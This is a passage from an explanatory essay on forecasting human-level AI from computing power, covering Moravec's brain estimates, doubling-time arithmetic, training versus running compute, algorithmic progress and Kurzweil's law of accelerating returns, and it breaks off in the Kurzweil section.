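# Forecasting AI from computing power: why the method lost attention in the 2000s and how scaling laws brought it back

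## How a date for AI is calculated from computing power

A compute-based forecast is a dated prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) based on how much computing power will be available and how much AI needs. "Compute" means the amount of calculation a computer does or can do. From the 1970s to the 1990s, a few researchers used the method to predict when human-level AI would arrive, meaning AI that can do about everything a person can do intellectually. The best known of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

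The method pointed to the 2020s, but it lost its standing among researchers in the 2000s. Processor clock speeds had stopped rising, and AI had made little visible progress. Interest returned after 2018, when measurements showed that neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers) improve predictably with the computation used to train them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), treats "compute-centric models" as one of the main ways to forecast AI, alongside expert surveys and prediction markets. Interest could fade in the 2000s and recover by the 2020s partly because such a forecast combines several claims, and events can refute one of them without refuting the others.

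### The three steps

A forecaster first estimates how much computing power the task needs. For human-level AI, this is usually a brain estimate, the computing speed that would match a human brain. Moravec, for instance, compared the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. Older forecasts state the estimate in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), while newer ones use FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second).

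The next step is to extend the trend in how much computing power a fixed budget buys. The choice of budget affects the date as much as the trend does. Moravec chose about $1,000, reasoning that machines with human abilities would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans.

Finally, the forecaster assumes that the software will arrive once the hardware exists. Moravec argued this because programs for reading text, recognizing speech and steering vehicles had improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers.

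Forecasting from computing power predicts an ability indirectly, and a direct forecast works better where one is possible. In 1995 the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues describe this as an exception among mostly poor AI forecasts, and suggest that it succeeded because chess has an accepted scale of performance. General intelligence has no such scale, so a compute-based forecast extends the line for computing power instead, and needs further assumptions to get from computing power to the ability.

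### The formula

If computing power doubles at a steady pace, the date follows from one line of arithmetic:

**years to wait = doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power available)**

The number of doublings needed to reach the required computing power is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of required to available power. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a thousandfold gap takes about ten. That is about ten years if computing power doubles every year, or twenty if it doubles every two years.

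Forecasters have had widely differing doubling times to choose from. According to Moravec, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs are chips that perform many calculations at once, and developers now train most AI on them. The study found that the speed a dollar buys doubled only every 2.46 years, and it lists earlier estimates ranging from 1.5 to 4.4 years. A more recent Epoch AI analysis, which weights AI chips by how much buyers spent on them, gives 1.7 years for 2023 to 2025.

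| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Thousandfold gap | Millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Moravec, late 1990s | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, AI chips, 2023–2025 | 17 years | 34 years |
| 2.46 years | Epoch AI, GPUs, 2006–2021 | 25 years | 49 years |
| 4.4 years | Slowest earlier estimate in the same study | 44 years | 88 years |

A forecaster who faced a thousandfold gap in 1998 would have written 2008 with the first of these figures and 2042 with the last.

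An error in the brain estimate affects the date less, because the date depends on the logarithm of the gap in computing power. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) calculated that if the brain needed ten times more computation than his upper figure, the date would be only three to five years later. He used doubling times of 12 and 18 months. With a doubling time of 2.46 years, the same tenfold error would delay the date by about eight years. A forecaster who assumes too short a doubling time will therefore also underestimate the effect of an error in the brain estimate.

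The "power available" depends on how much money is spent per machine. Moravec gave a simplified example in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, which appears in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). Suppose that a workstation costing $100,000 a year delivers 100 MIPS, that AI needs a million times more, and that the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with one workstation each reach the goal in year 20. If all but ten are dismissed and each of those ten gets a $10 million machine, the hardware suffices in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, but the example shows that a different use of money can move the date by six years without any change in technology. His own dates moved partly for this reason. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described going from a forecast of about ten years,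 given a programme on the scale of Apollo, to one of about 2030 for a $1,000 computer.

### What exactly doubles

Writers on this subject often use "Moore's law" to mean any of three trends. Strictly, Moore's law is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore tracked several quantities in the 1960s, including cost per transistor and logic speed, and transistor count gave the smooth curve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that the semiconductor industry later adopted that curve for its official roadmap, so the law became partly a plan for the industry to follow.

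Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs each second. For decades it rose along with transistor counts, and people came to treat the two as the same thing. Bostrom, for example, describes Moore's law in his main text as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months, but concedes in a note that Moore had written about circuit density.

Price-performance is how much computing speed a fixed sum of money buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines it for GPUs as calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. The formula requires the trend in price-performance. Bostrom agreed in a postscript of August 2000, writing that the relevant quantity is how much computing power, say, 100 million dollars will buy, however fast the individual processors are. He added that the measures had moved together so far but might diverge.

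Clock speeds stalled around 2005, when smaller transistors no longer used proportionally less power. But price-performance kept doubling throughout Epoch AI's series of chips from 2006 to 2021, all of which date from after the stall, as manufacturers put more and more processing units to work in parallel. The stall therefore did not refute forecasts based on price-performance. Price-performance did grow more slowly after the stall than in the late 1990s, when it doubled every year, and slower growth makes every forecast date later.

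Price-performance has its own weaknesses as a measure. It normally uses the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, but real programs run slower. It also leaves out costs that appear only at scale. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the price of Nvidia's H100 chip at about $30,000 but notes that a large training run also needs cooling, power delivery and fast connections among thousands of chips. Price-performance also improves unevenly. Epoch AI found that it was almost flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

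### Running an AI system and training one

A brain estimate is a figure for running compute, the computation needed to operate an AI system, measured in operations per second. Training compute is the total computation used to teach a system before anyone uses it, measured in FLOP, the number of operations.

An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Suppose a future system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. One chip could run it, but training it would take a thousand chips a year, even at peak speed. A forecast based only on when a single chip can match the brain therefore gives a date when a single chip is not enough to create the system.

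Training also has to be done only once, after which the network can be copied any number of times, whereas running it takes compute with every use. Moravec anticipated this arrangement in 1998, when he imagined factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor. They would work through large sets of training data and produce compact programs to copy into each robot. But he calculated his date from running compute alone. Most forecasts since 2018 start from training compute, because training sets the limit on what modern systems can do.

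Developers can trade training compute for running compute to some extent, for example by letting a smaller network work longer on each problem. Epoch AI assumes that ten to a hundred times more running compute can replace about ten times more training compute. The trade stops working beyond a few factors of ten.

Spending on training has also grown. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap closes in a little over four years. Falling chip prices alone would take far longer to close it, and most of the difference comes from developers spending more.

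### Counting better methods as more computation

Forecasters measure algorithmic progress, or improvements in training methods, in the same unit as hardware. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the computation, adopting it helps a developer as much as buying twice as many chips. Forecasters therefore multiply the training compute by the gain in efficiency and call the product effective compute.

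Counting algorithmic progress as well as hardware progress makes the forecast date much earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses estimates that hardware price-performance improves about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms improve about threefold. At those rates, a model that required 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have required about 1,000 in 2024. With the same rates, the formula gives 26 years to close a thousandfold gap through hardware alone, and five years through both.

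Better algorithms also make finished systems cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms.

The rate of algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than the price of a chip. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computation needed for training falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. Software progress alone would close a thousandfold gap in ten years at the low end of that interval and in less than two at the high end. Much of the gain may come from better training data, so "algorithmic" is a loose name for it.

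There may be no fixed rate at which better algorithms substitute for more computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the LSTM, an older neural network design, with the Transformer, the design behind current language models. In small experiments, at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested gave a combined efficiency gain of about eightfold. When the researchers extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to an early form of the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain by itself. The extrapolation spans many orders of magnitude, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but it suggests that some methods help only those who already have a lot of compute. If so, forecasters can't simply multiply hardware and algorithmic gains as if they were independent.

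Current models multiply them anyway, as an approximation. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines investment with hardware price-performance to get the physical FLOP available in a given year, then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP. It compares this with the estimated amount required and gives a probability for each year, whereas Moravec gave a decade.

### Three claims in one date

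Every forecast of this kind makes three claims, each of which can be wrong independently: when a given amount of computing power will exist at a given price (the hardware claim), how much computing power is enough for AI (the requirement claim), and how soon AI will follow (the software claim).

The hardware claim is the easiest to check because chips have prices and published speeds. It fails if the doubling time lengthens or if nobody spends the assumed budget on AI.

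The claim about how much computing power AI requires is harder to establish. Anders Sandberg, another commentator on Moravec's paper, argued that the retina is too specialized to stand for the whole brain and that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too low. If computing power doubles every year, even a 100-fold error delays the date by less than seven years. Modern forecasts are more sensitive to such errors, and Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes in the biological assumptions can move the result by decades. The formula implies shifts of that size when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude and doublings take two years or more. A forecaster can also estimate the wrong quantity, by calculating the computing power needed to run a mind when the real obstacle is training one.

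Hanson objected to Moravec's claim about software. Progress had followed processor speed in chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. But Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they considered them limited by computing speed. They worked instead on problems they believed to be limited by how much a program knows, where faster machines might make no difference. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but maintained that under existing conditions computing power determined the rate of progress. His evidence was inconclusive because it came from the fields where his thesis was most likely to hold. The gap remains in newer work. Sarma and colleagues write that the step from brain-equivalent compute to general AI is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

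By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but Bostrom, who noted this in a postscript that month, saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. For the largest machines, the hardware had arrived on schedule. Either AI needed more computing power than estimated or the software was late, and the lack of a breakthrough was consistent with both. It also did not refute the published dates, because Moravec's was for $1,000 machines in the 2020s and Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to hardware this powerful.

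The cases are in chronological order, starting with the forecasts of Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Bostrom. Next come the stall in clock speeds and the change in opinion during the 2000s, followed by graphics processors, scaling laws and the forecasts based on them since 2020. Readers can then compare the old predicted dates with what happened.

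## Hans Moravec's forecasts, 1976 to 1998

In the mid-1970s Hans Moravec was a doctoral student at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, writing programs to steer a camera-equipped vehicle around obstacles. The PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, took several minutes to process each picture, and Moravec decided that computers were far too slow for the job. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing machines were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

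### A millionfold gap

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec compared the PDP-10 with human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million points. The brain's visual area is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on a picture, such as picking out edges. He therefore assumed that the brain performs a thousand operations on each point. At ten pictures a second, that makes 10 billion operations a second. The PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million points, or about 6,000 operations a second, which made it 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision.

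Moravec then acknowledged that a clever program could skip much of this work, and cut the figure to 100,000 PDP-10s. His second estimate was based on the whole nervous system. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, they produce 40 trillion bits per second, compared with at most about 10 million for the PDP-10. He called this gap "about a million" too, though the division gives four million. The two estimates agree less closely than they appear to, since one covers vision and the other the whole brain.

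Moravec expected the gap to close in about ten years. The price of electronic components had been falling tenfold every five years. He predicted a hundredfold fall over the next five years, as microprocessors spread into stoves, televisions and cars, and a tenfold fall over the five after that. In 1976, a million dollars bought about a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. By 1986, he expected it to buy the equivalent of a million. Spending on a large system would thus provide a thousandfold increase in computing power, and falling prices would provide another. At the historical rate, prices would have taken 15 years to fall that far, so his date depended on a speed-up that had barely begun. The forty-year forecast that later writers have credited to the essay comes from Moravec's 1988 book.

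In the essay, Moravec argued for the importance of computing power by analogy with flight. Designers of underpowered aircraft struggled with the fine points of aerodynamics, whereas "with enough power anything will fly", a line that Albanie (2025) quoted half a century later in *Reflections on 2025*. Moravec thought AI researchers were in the same position as those designers. He wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known, and that researchers spent their effort looking for solutions that needed less computing power and might not exist.

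McCarthy called that claim "simply false" in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, although he conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase. He also argued that if brute force could solve vision, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it slowly. By Moravec's own arithmetic, a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about two days, for one picture, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model, the KL-10, would need about nine hours.

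The objection is a good one, because a correct program gives the correct answer at any speed, and nobody had such a program. Moravec's best answer is in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the version he published in the magazine *Analog* in 1978. He often had to spend hours processing tens of pictures to find out whether a change to his program had helped. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so a single test would have taken days or weeks. On this account, researchers need fast machines to discover what the program should be. This is a more modest claim than saying the solutions are already known, and most of Moravec's later argument depends on it.

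### *Mind Children* and the cheaper machine

Nobody funded a crash program, and in the next versions of his forecast Moravec predicted that computers costing millions of dollars would reach human competence in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he thought even that was unlikely, because AI laboratories were buying smaller computers. In the preface to his book *Robot* (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, 1998), he described the *Analog* article as an implausible call for someone to invest billions of dollars to get one humanlike machine. He decided to redo the estimates and forecast when computers that people would buy anyway would be powerful enough.

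In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec now put the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second. He estimated the retina's computation and scaled it up according to the number of neurons in the brain. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. The two dates are consistent because a ten-thousandfold fall in price takes a little over 13 halvings, or about 20 years at 18 months each, the rate he gave for the 1980s.

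Those dates are for hardware. The book was less exact about intelligence. According to Kirkus Reviews (1988), it opens with Moravec's belief that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. In another passage, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, he expects machines to become as complex as people "within the next century". The best-known version of the forecast is human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028, which is based on a calculation about the power of a personal computer.

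Moravec later blurred the difference between his statement about computer prices and his belief about robots. In the 1998 preface he summarized *Mind Children* as having scheduled "humanlike performance" for $10,000 personal computers in forty years, which changes both the price and the thing predicted. Anyone checking the book against events therefore has to choose between the precise, conditional statement about prices and the belief about robots, for which Moravec did not calculate how long the software would take.

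### From the retina to the brain

Moravec published his most careful estimate in 1998, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started from the retina because neuroscientists understood it well and because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina reports edges and movements at about a million places in the image, roughly ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The rest is multiplication:

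- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS for the brain

The factor of 100,000 is the ratio of the brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimeters, to the retina's. *Rise of the Robots*, a later magazine article by Moravec, used weight instead. Only a thin layer of the retina processes images, and it weighs about 0.02 grams. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much, which he rounded up to get the same 100 million MIPS. This is ten times the figure in *Mind Children*, mainly because he had stopped counting neurons. Neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so comparing volumes gives the brain more computing power than comparing neuron counts.

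Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS assumes a very efficient program that does the same job as the brain by reproducing what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together. Copying the brain cell by cell would take more computing power. The figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, and Moravec acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second.

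Programmers could write such a program for the retina because they knew what the retina computes. Nobody knew this for most of the cortex, the outer part of the brain on which thought largely depends. An efficient imitation of the retina is therefore weak evidence of how many instructions an efficient imitation of the cortex would take. The hardware estimate also assumes that someone will discover what the cortex does, which faster chips do not guarantee.

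Anders Sandberg objected in the peer commentary that the retina is too specialized, partly because its layout is flat and repetitive, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. For his own rough estimate, he divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of neurons, with 100 trillion links between them, each carrying about 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that comes to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

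Sandberg also preferred to compare the retina and the brain by number of neurons. He gave the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and this smaller multiplier lowers the brain estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. By this comparison Moravec's figure was too large, but Sandberg mistakenly concluded that it was too low. The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 were already within that range, at a few million MIPS.

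Moravec defended using volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favor the most computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He admitted that the retina was not typical and said he would use another part of the brain if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. The retina has to be thin and transparent. This might have forced evolution to pack it unusually efficiently, which would make his estimate too high, or ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use, which would make it too low. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

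The methods' estimates of the brain's computing power range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a difference of about 13 doublings, or 20 years if computers double in power every 18 months. Uncertainty about the brain alone was therefore enough to widen a forecast for the 2020s to anywhere between the 2010s and the 2030s.

### The check against Deep Blue

Moravec looked for support in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so a general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to equal Deep Blue, one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brainpower to the strange problems of chess, and he took the close match as confirmation of the estimate.

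The check is weak because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. Had the brain estimate been ten times higher, the fraction would have been one three-hundredth, which would have sounded just as plausible because evolution never prepared anyone to play chess. The match is evidence against a brain estimate below 3 million MIPS, assuming the brain is no better than Deep Blue's program at turning computation into good chess moves.

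Moravec also compared the memory of brains and computers. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS of its estimated computing power. Computers had historically kept roughly the same ratio, which Moravec attributed to buyers wanting machines that respond on a human timescale. The match with the brain depends on the guess of one byte per synapse and adds little to the argument.

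### Working out the date

By Moravec's account, a typical AI program in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS. The brain estimate was 200,000 times larger, a gap of 17.6 doublings. The formula gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Years to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17.6 | About 2016 |
| 18 months | 26.4 | About 2024 |
| 24 months | 35.2 | About 2033 |

Moravec wrote that computers were doubling in power every 12 months and that the pace might quicken. Yet he predicted suitable machines in the 2020s, and home computers with 100 million MIPS "before 2030". Those dates fit the slower 18-month rate of the 1980s better. In *Rise of the Robots*, he likewise allowed 30 or 40 years "at the present pace" to close a millionfold gap, although yearly doubling would close it in 20. His dates were therefore less optimistic than the growth rate he quoted, and could still hold if growth slowed somewhat.

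Moravec considered whether progress would stop. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on chips measured about 3 micrometers, engineers had warned that chips were near their limits. Manufacturers got past that point with solutions already available in research laboratories. In 1996 the press reported new warnings about the cost of factories, leaking electrons, crowded wiring and heat. Moravec expected manufacturers to overcome these problems too. He predicted that existing techniques would last another decade and produce chips with over 100,000 MIPS, and that components exploiting quantum effects would then gradually take over. He based the first prediction on working prototypes in company laboratories, and the second on devices that researchers had demonstrated mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero.

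The date also depended on nobody building a human-level machine earlier on a supercomputer. Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the brain's computing power, and that their successors would exceed it ten years later. In the published exchange, David Villa, another commentator, asked why nobody would spend $20 million to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions and that too few people saw the need. He compared AI with atomic physics before the Second World War, which had little support until the bomb made it important to governments. He wrote that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020" without a crash project that might bring it only a few years sooner.

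In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away, and asked whether this was going to be like fusion power. Moravec answered that the hardware date had moved closer, from 2030 to about 2025. He had raised his estimate of the power needed tenfold and cut the price of an acceptable machine from $10,000 to $1,000, but faster growth in computing had more than made up for both. His answer is fair as far as hardware goes. But the two changes together added more than six doublings, or about ten years at the 1980s rate, so the forecast now depended heavily on the growth rate of the 1990s.

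### Thirty years at one MIPS

In 1998, Moravec had to explain why he expected rapid progress when AI had progressed so little since the 1950s. Many experienced AI researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries. Moravec argued that AI had not yet had enough computing power for a fair test. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS, a stagnation he called "the big freeze". By his comparisons with animals, 1 MIPS was barely the brainpower of an insect.

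Money was the main reason the computing power available to AI researchers stayed flat from the mid-1960s to 1990. *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of Moravec's *Robot*, traces what they could afford. In the mid-1960s, American defense funding after Sputnik gave them access to $10 million computers. They used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Each new generation offered the same power for less money, and the savings bought computers for a growing number of researchers. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer provided 1 MIPS, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so better chips began to give them faster machines. The typical AI program had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

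Habit played a part as well. Moravec told Hanson that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that more power was unnecessary.

Computer chess serves as a rough comparison group. Because chess programs brought publicity, manufacturers lent their largest machines to run them throughout the freeze. As Moravec's theory predicts, the programs improved steadily, from beginner level in the 1950s to world champion in 1997. But chess differs from most intelligent behavior in more than its access to hardware. Włodzisław Duch, a specialist in neural computing, noted in his commentary that the right structure for a chess program was relatively simple, essentially a search through possible moves, but that the right structure was much harder to find for Go and harder still for everyday thinking. He recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences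 per second its machines would perform, and that the project had produced little.

Hanson asked whose computer determined the pace of progress. If it was the best machine available to any researcher, the claim of a freeze needed more evidence, because some laboratories had owned powerful parallel computers such as the Connection Machine before 1990. Moravec had tried one with 4,096 small processors in 1992. Slow communication between the processors held his robot mapping program to about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his desktop workstation. He wrote that other users had the same trouble and that the machines stood largely idle.

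Because of the freeze in computing power, hardly anyone had tested Moravec's claim before 1990. The poor record from those years is therefore much weaker evidence against him, though it also gives him little support. His positive evidence came almost entirely from the eight years after 1990 and from the few fields that had escaped the freeze.

### Why the software was supposed to follow

AI programs improved over those eight years. They had begun to read printed text and take dictation, and in 1995 an experimental vehicle crossed the United States, steering itself more than 95% of the way. In 1996 a theorem-proving program ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for 60 years. In robot vision, Moravec could match tasks to the computing power they needed. Tracking a white line took 1 MIPS, following a road about 100,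 and a coarse sense of three-dimensional space about 1,000. His data ended at around 10,000 MIPS, for finding objects in clutter, which programs had done by running for an hour on much slower machines. He extrapolated from there to 100 million MIPS.

Moravec also saw a change in how programmers worked. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were hand-crafted to save every instruction. At 100 MIPS, programs weighed so many possibilities that learning from examples set their parameters better than a programmer could. Text recognition changed in the same way, from good programs in the late 1980s that used hand-built detectors for parts of letters to the best programs a decade later, which learned everything from data. More computing power reduced the amount of software that people had to write, which is a stronger reason to expect better hardware to lead to better software than the fact that the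 two had improved together.

Moravec took biology as evidence that learning could accomplish a great deal. The human genome contains a few billion bits of information, far too little to specify each connection among 100 billion neurons. He concluded that the brain starts out as largely regular structures, which experience then shapes.

Robots would have an advantage over animals in learning, because a manufacturer can copy what one machine has learned into all the others. Moravec therefore proposed training them on large factory computers. If price rose in proportion to computing power, a factory computer 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's $1,000 processor would cost about $1 million. A company could afford that, so the need for training did not seem to push back his forecast. But he did not estimate how long such a computer would have to run, and without that figure nobody could calculate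 the total computation needed for training.

Hanson argued that many fields of AI lacked knowledge rather than speed. In reply, Moravec blamed McCarthy and other pioneers for trying to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He argued that most human ability was unconscious and needed both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would deliver that knowledge, Moravec pointed to trial and error. He estimated that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, and that engineers were making the same progress about ten million times faster. He expected a robot industry to pay for the engineers' experiments, since a robot that sees or moves a little better is worth more to its owner.

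### Lizard, mouse, monkey, human

That expectation led Moravec to predict four generations of general-purpose robots, each matching an animal's brainpower and each taking about a decade. *Rise of the Robots* gives the figures for computing power. It also dates the first and last generations, and the dates between follow from the ten-year steps.

| Generation | Date | Computing power | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
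| Lizard-like | 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Does simple chores exactly as programmed |
| Mouse-like | 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Learns on the job from success and failure |
| Monkey-like | 2030 | 5 million MIPS | Rehearses tasks in a mental simulation |
| Human-like | 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Reasons, abstracts and generalizes |

The timetable is much slower than the hardware forecast. Computing power would need to double only about every two years to go from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS in 30 years. Moravec expected the hardware for a human-like robot to become affordable around 2025, some 15 years before the robot itself, so he did not assume that software would arrive at the same time as the computing power. He told Robot Books that he had become conservative in his old age and that "vigorous young developers" might get there in less than 30 years. In the preface he wrote that the timetable was probably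 too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run, because evolution had covered the later stages faster than the earlier ones.

It also made short-term predictions. Moravec hoped to see factory vehicles that could navigate unmapped areas by about 2000, small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005, and the first general-purpose robots by 2010. He had reason to be careful about such dates, since *Mind Children* had been wrong about household robots. In the 1980s, several companies had sold cleaning and security robots that followed prearranged routes, and he had expected better ones to come. Customers lost interest when they found that a specialist programmer had to visit every time they wanted to change a route, and the companies failed.

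In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that he would be proved wrong about computing power if robots still lacked some animal or human skill after their computers had matched the whole brain. That would mean brains have an ability that computers lack, and researchers would have to identify it. He saw no sign of such an ability. But the test has no deadline, so a skill still missing in 2040 could mean that he had been wrong about computers, that matching the brain took more than 100 million MIPS, or that programmers needed more time.

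## Ray Kurzweil's and Nick Bostrom's forecasts, 1998 to 2005

Moravec assumed that computing power would keep growing at its recent rate. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of systems that read text and recognize speech, argued that the rate itself was rising, and predicted human-level AI by 2029. Nick Bostrom assumed a steady rate but allowed for a thousandfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power. Both men explained in more detail than Moravec how the software might be developed, and most of the critics' objections were to those explanations.

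### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil proposed what he called the law of accelerating returns. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that in every evolutionary process, the time between important events shortens as order increases. "Order" means how well information serves a purpose, which in biology is survival. Technology counts as an evolutionary process because people use each generation of tools to make the next, as when engineers design new chips on existing computers.

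Kurzweil applied the law to computing in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted how many instructions per second each of 49 well-known calculators and computers delivered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The figure rose across five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology followed an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it neared its limits and another replaced it.

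On this view, Moore's law describes only the fifth technology. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would continue the trend. Computing had changed technologies only four times before, a small sample from which to predict a fifth change. But his forecast depended on the new technology for a few years at most, because he expected $1,000 to buy the brain's computing power by the early 2020s.

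### Why the curve bends upward

Kurzweil used a logarithmic plot, on which equal steps up the vertical axis multiply speed by the same factor, so growth with a constant doubling time makes a straight line. His points curved upward because the doubling time had shrunk from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

He explained the curve with a small model. Let V be the computing speed that a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N total spending on computing. Kurzweil assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge in proportion to all the computing they have:

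- V ∝ W
- rate of increase of W ∝ N × V

If spending stays constant, W grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time. If spending grows exponentially, W's growth rate rises too, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth.

The bend in the model comes entirely from rising budgets and the assumption that twice as much computing produces knowledge twice as fast. Kurzweil had no measurements of knowledge to support that assumption. If chips become harder to improve as they shrink, larger budgets may only keep the doubling time from lengthening.

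He also fitted a formula to the machines of the twentieth century:

**log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11**

For the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. According to the formula, $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10⁹ in 2000, so the gap was 23 doublings. The date depends on how one extends the line:

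| Extension beyond 2000 | Doubling time | $1,000 buys a brain's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve | 14 months, falling to 11 | About 2024 |
| Straight line at the pace of 2000 | 14 months | About 2028 |
| Straight line at the average pace of 1900–2000 | 25 months | About 2048 |

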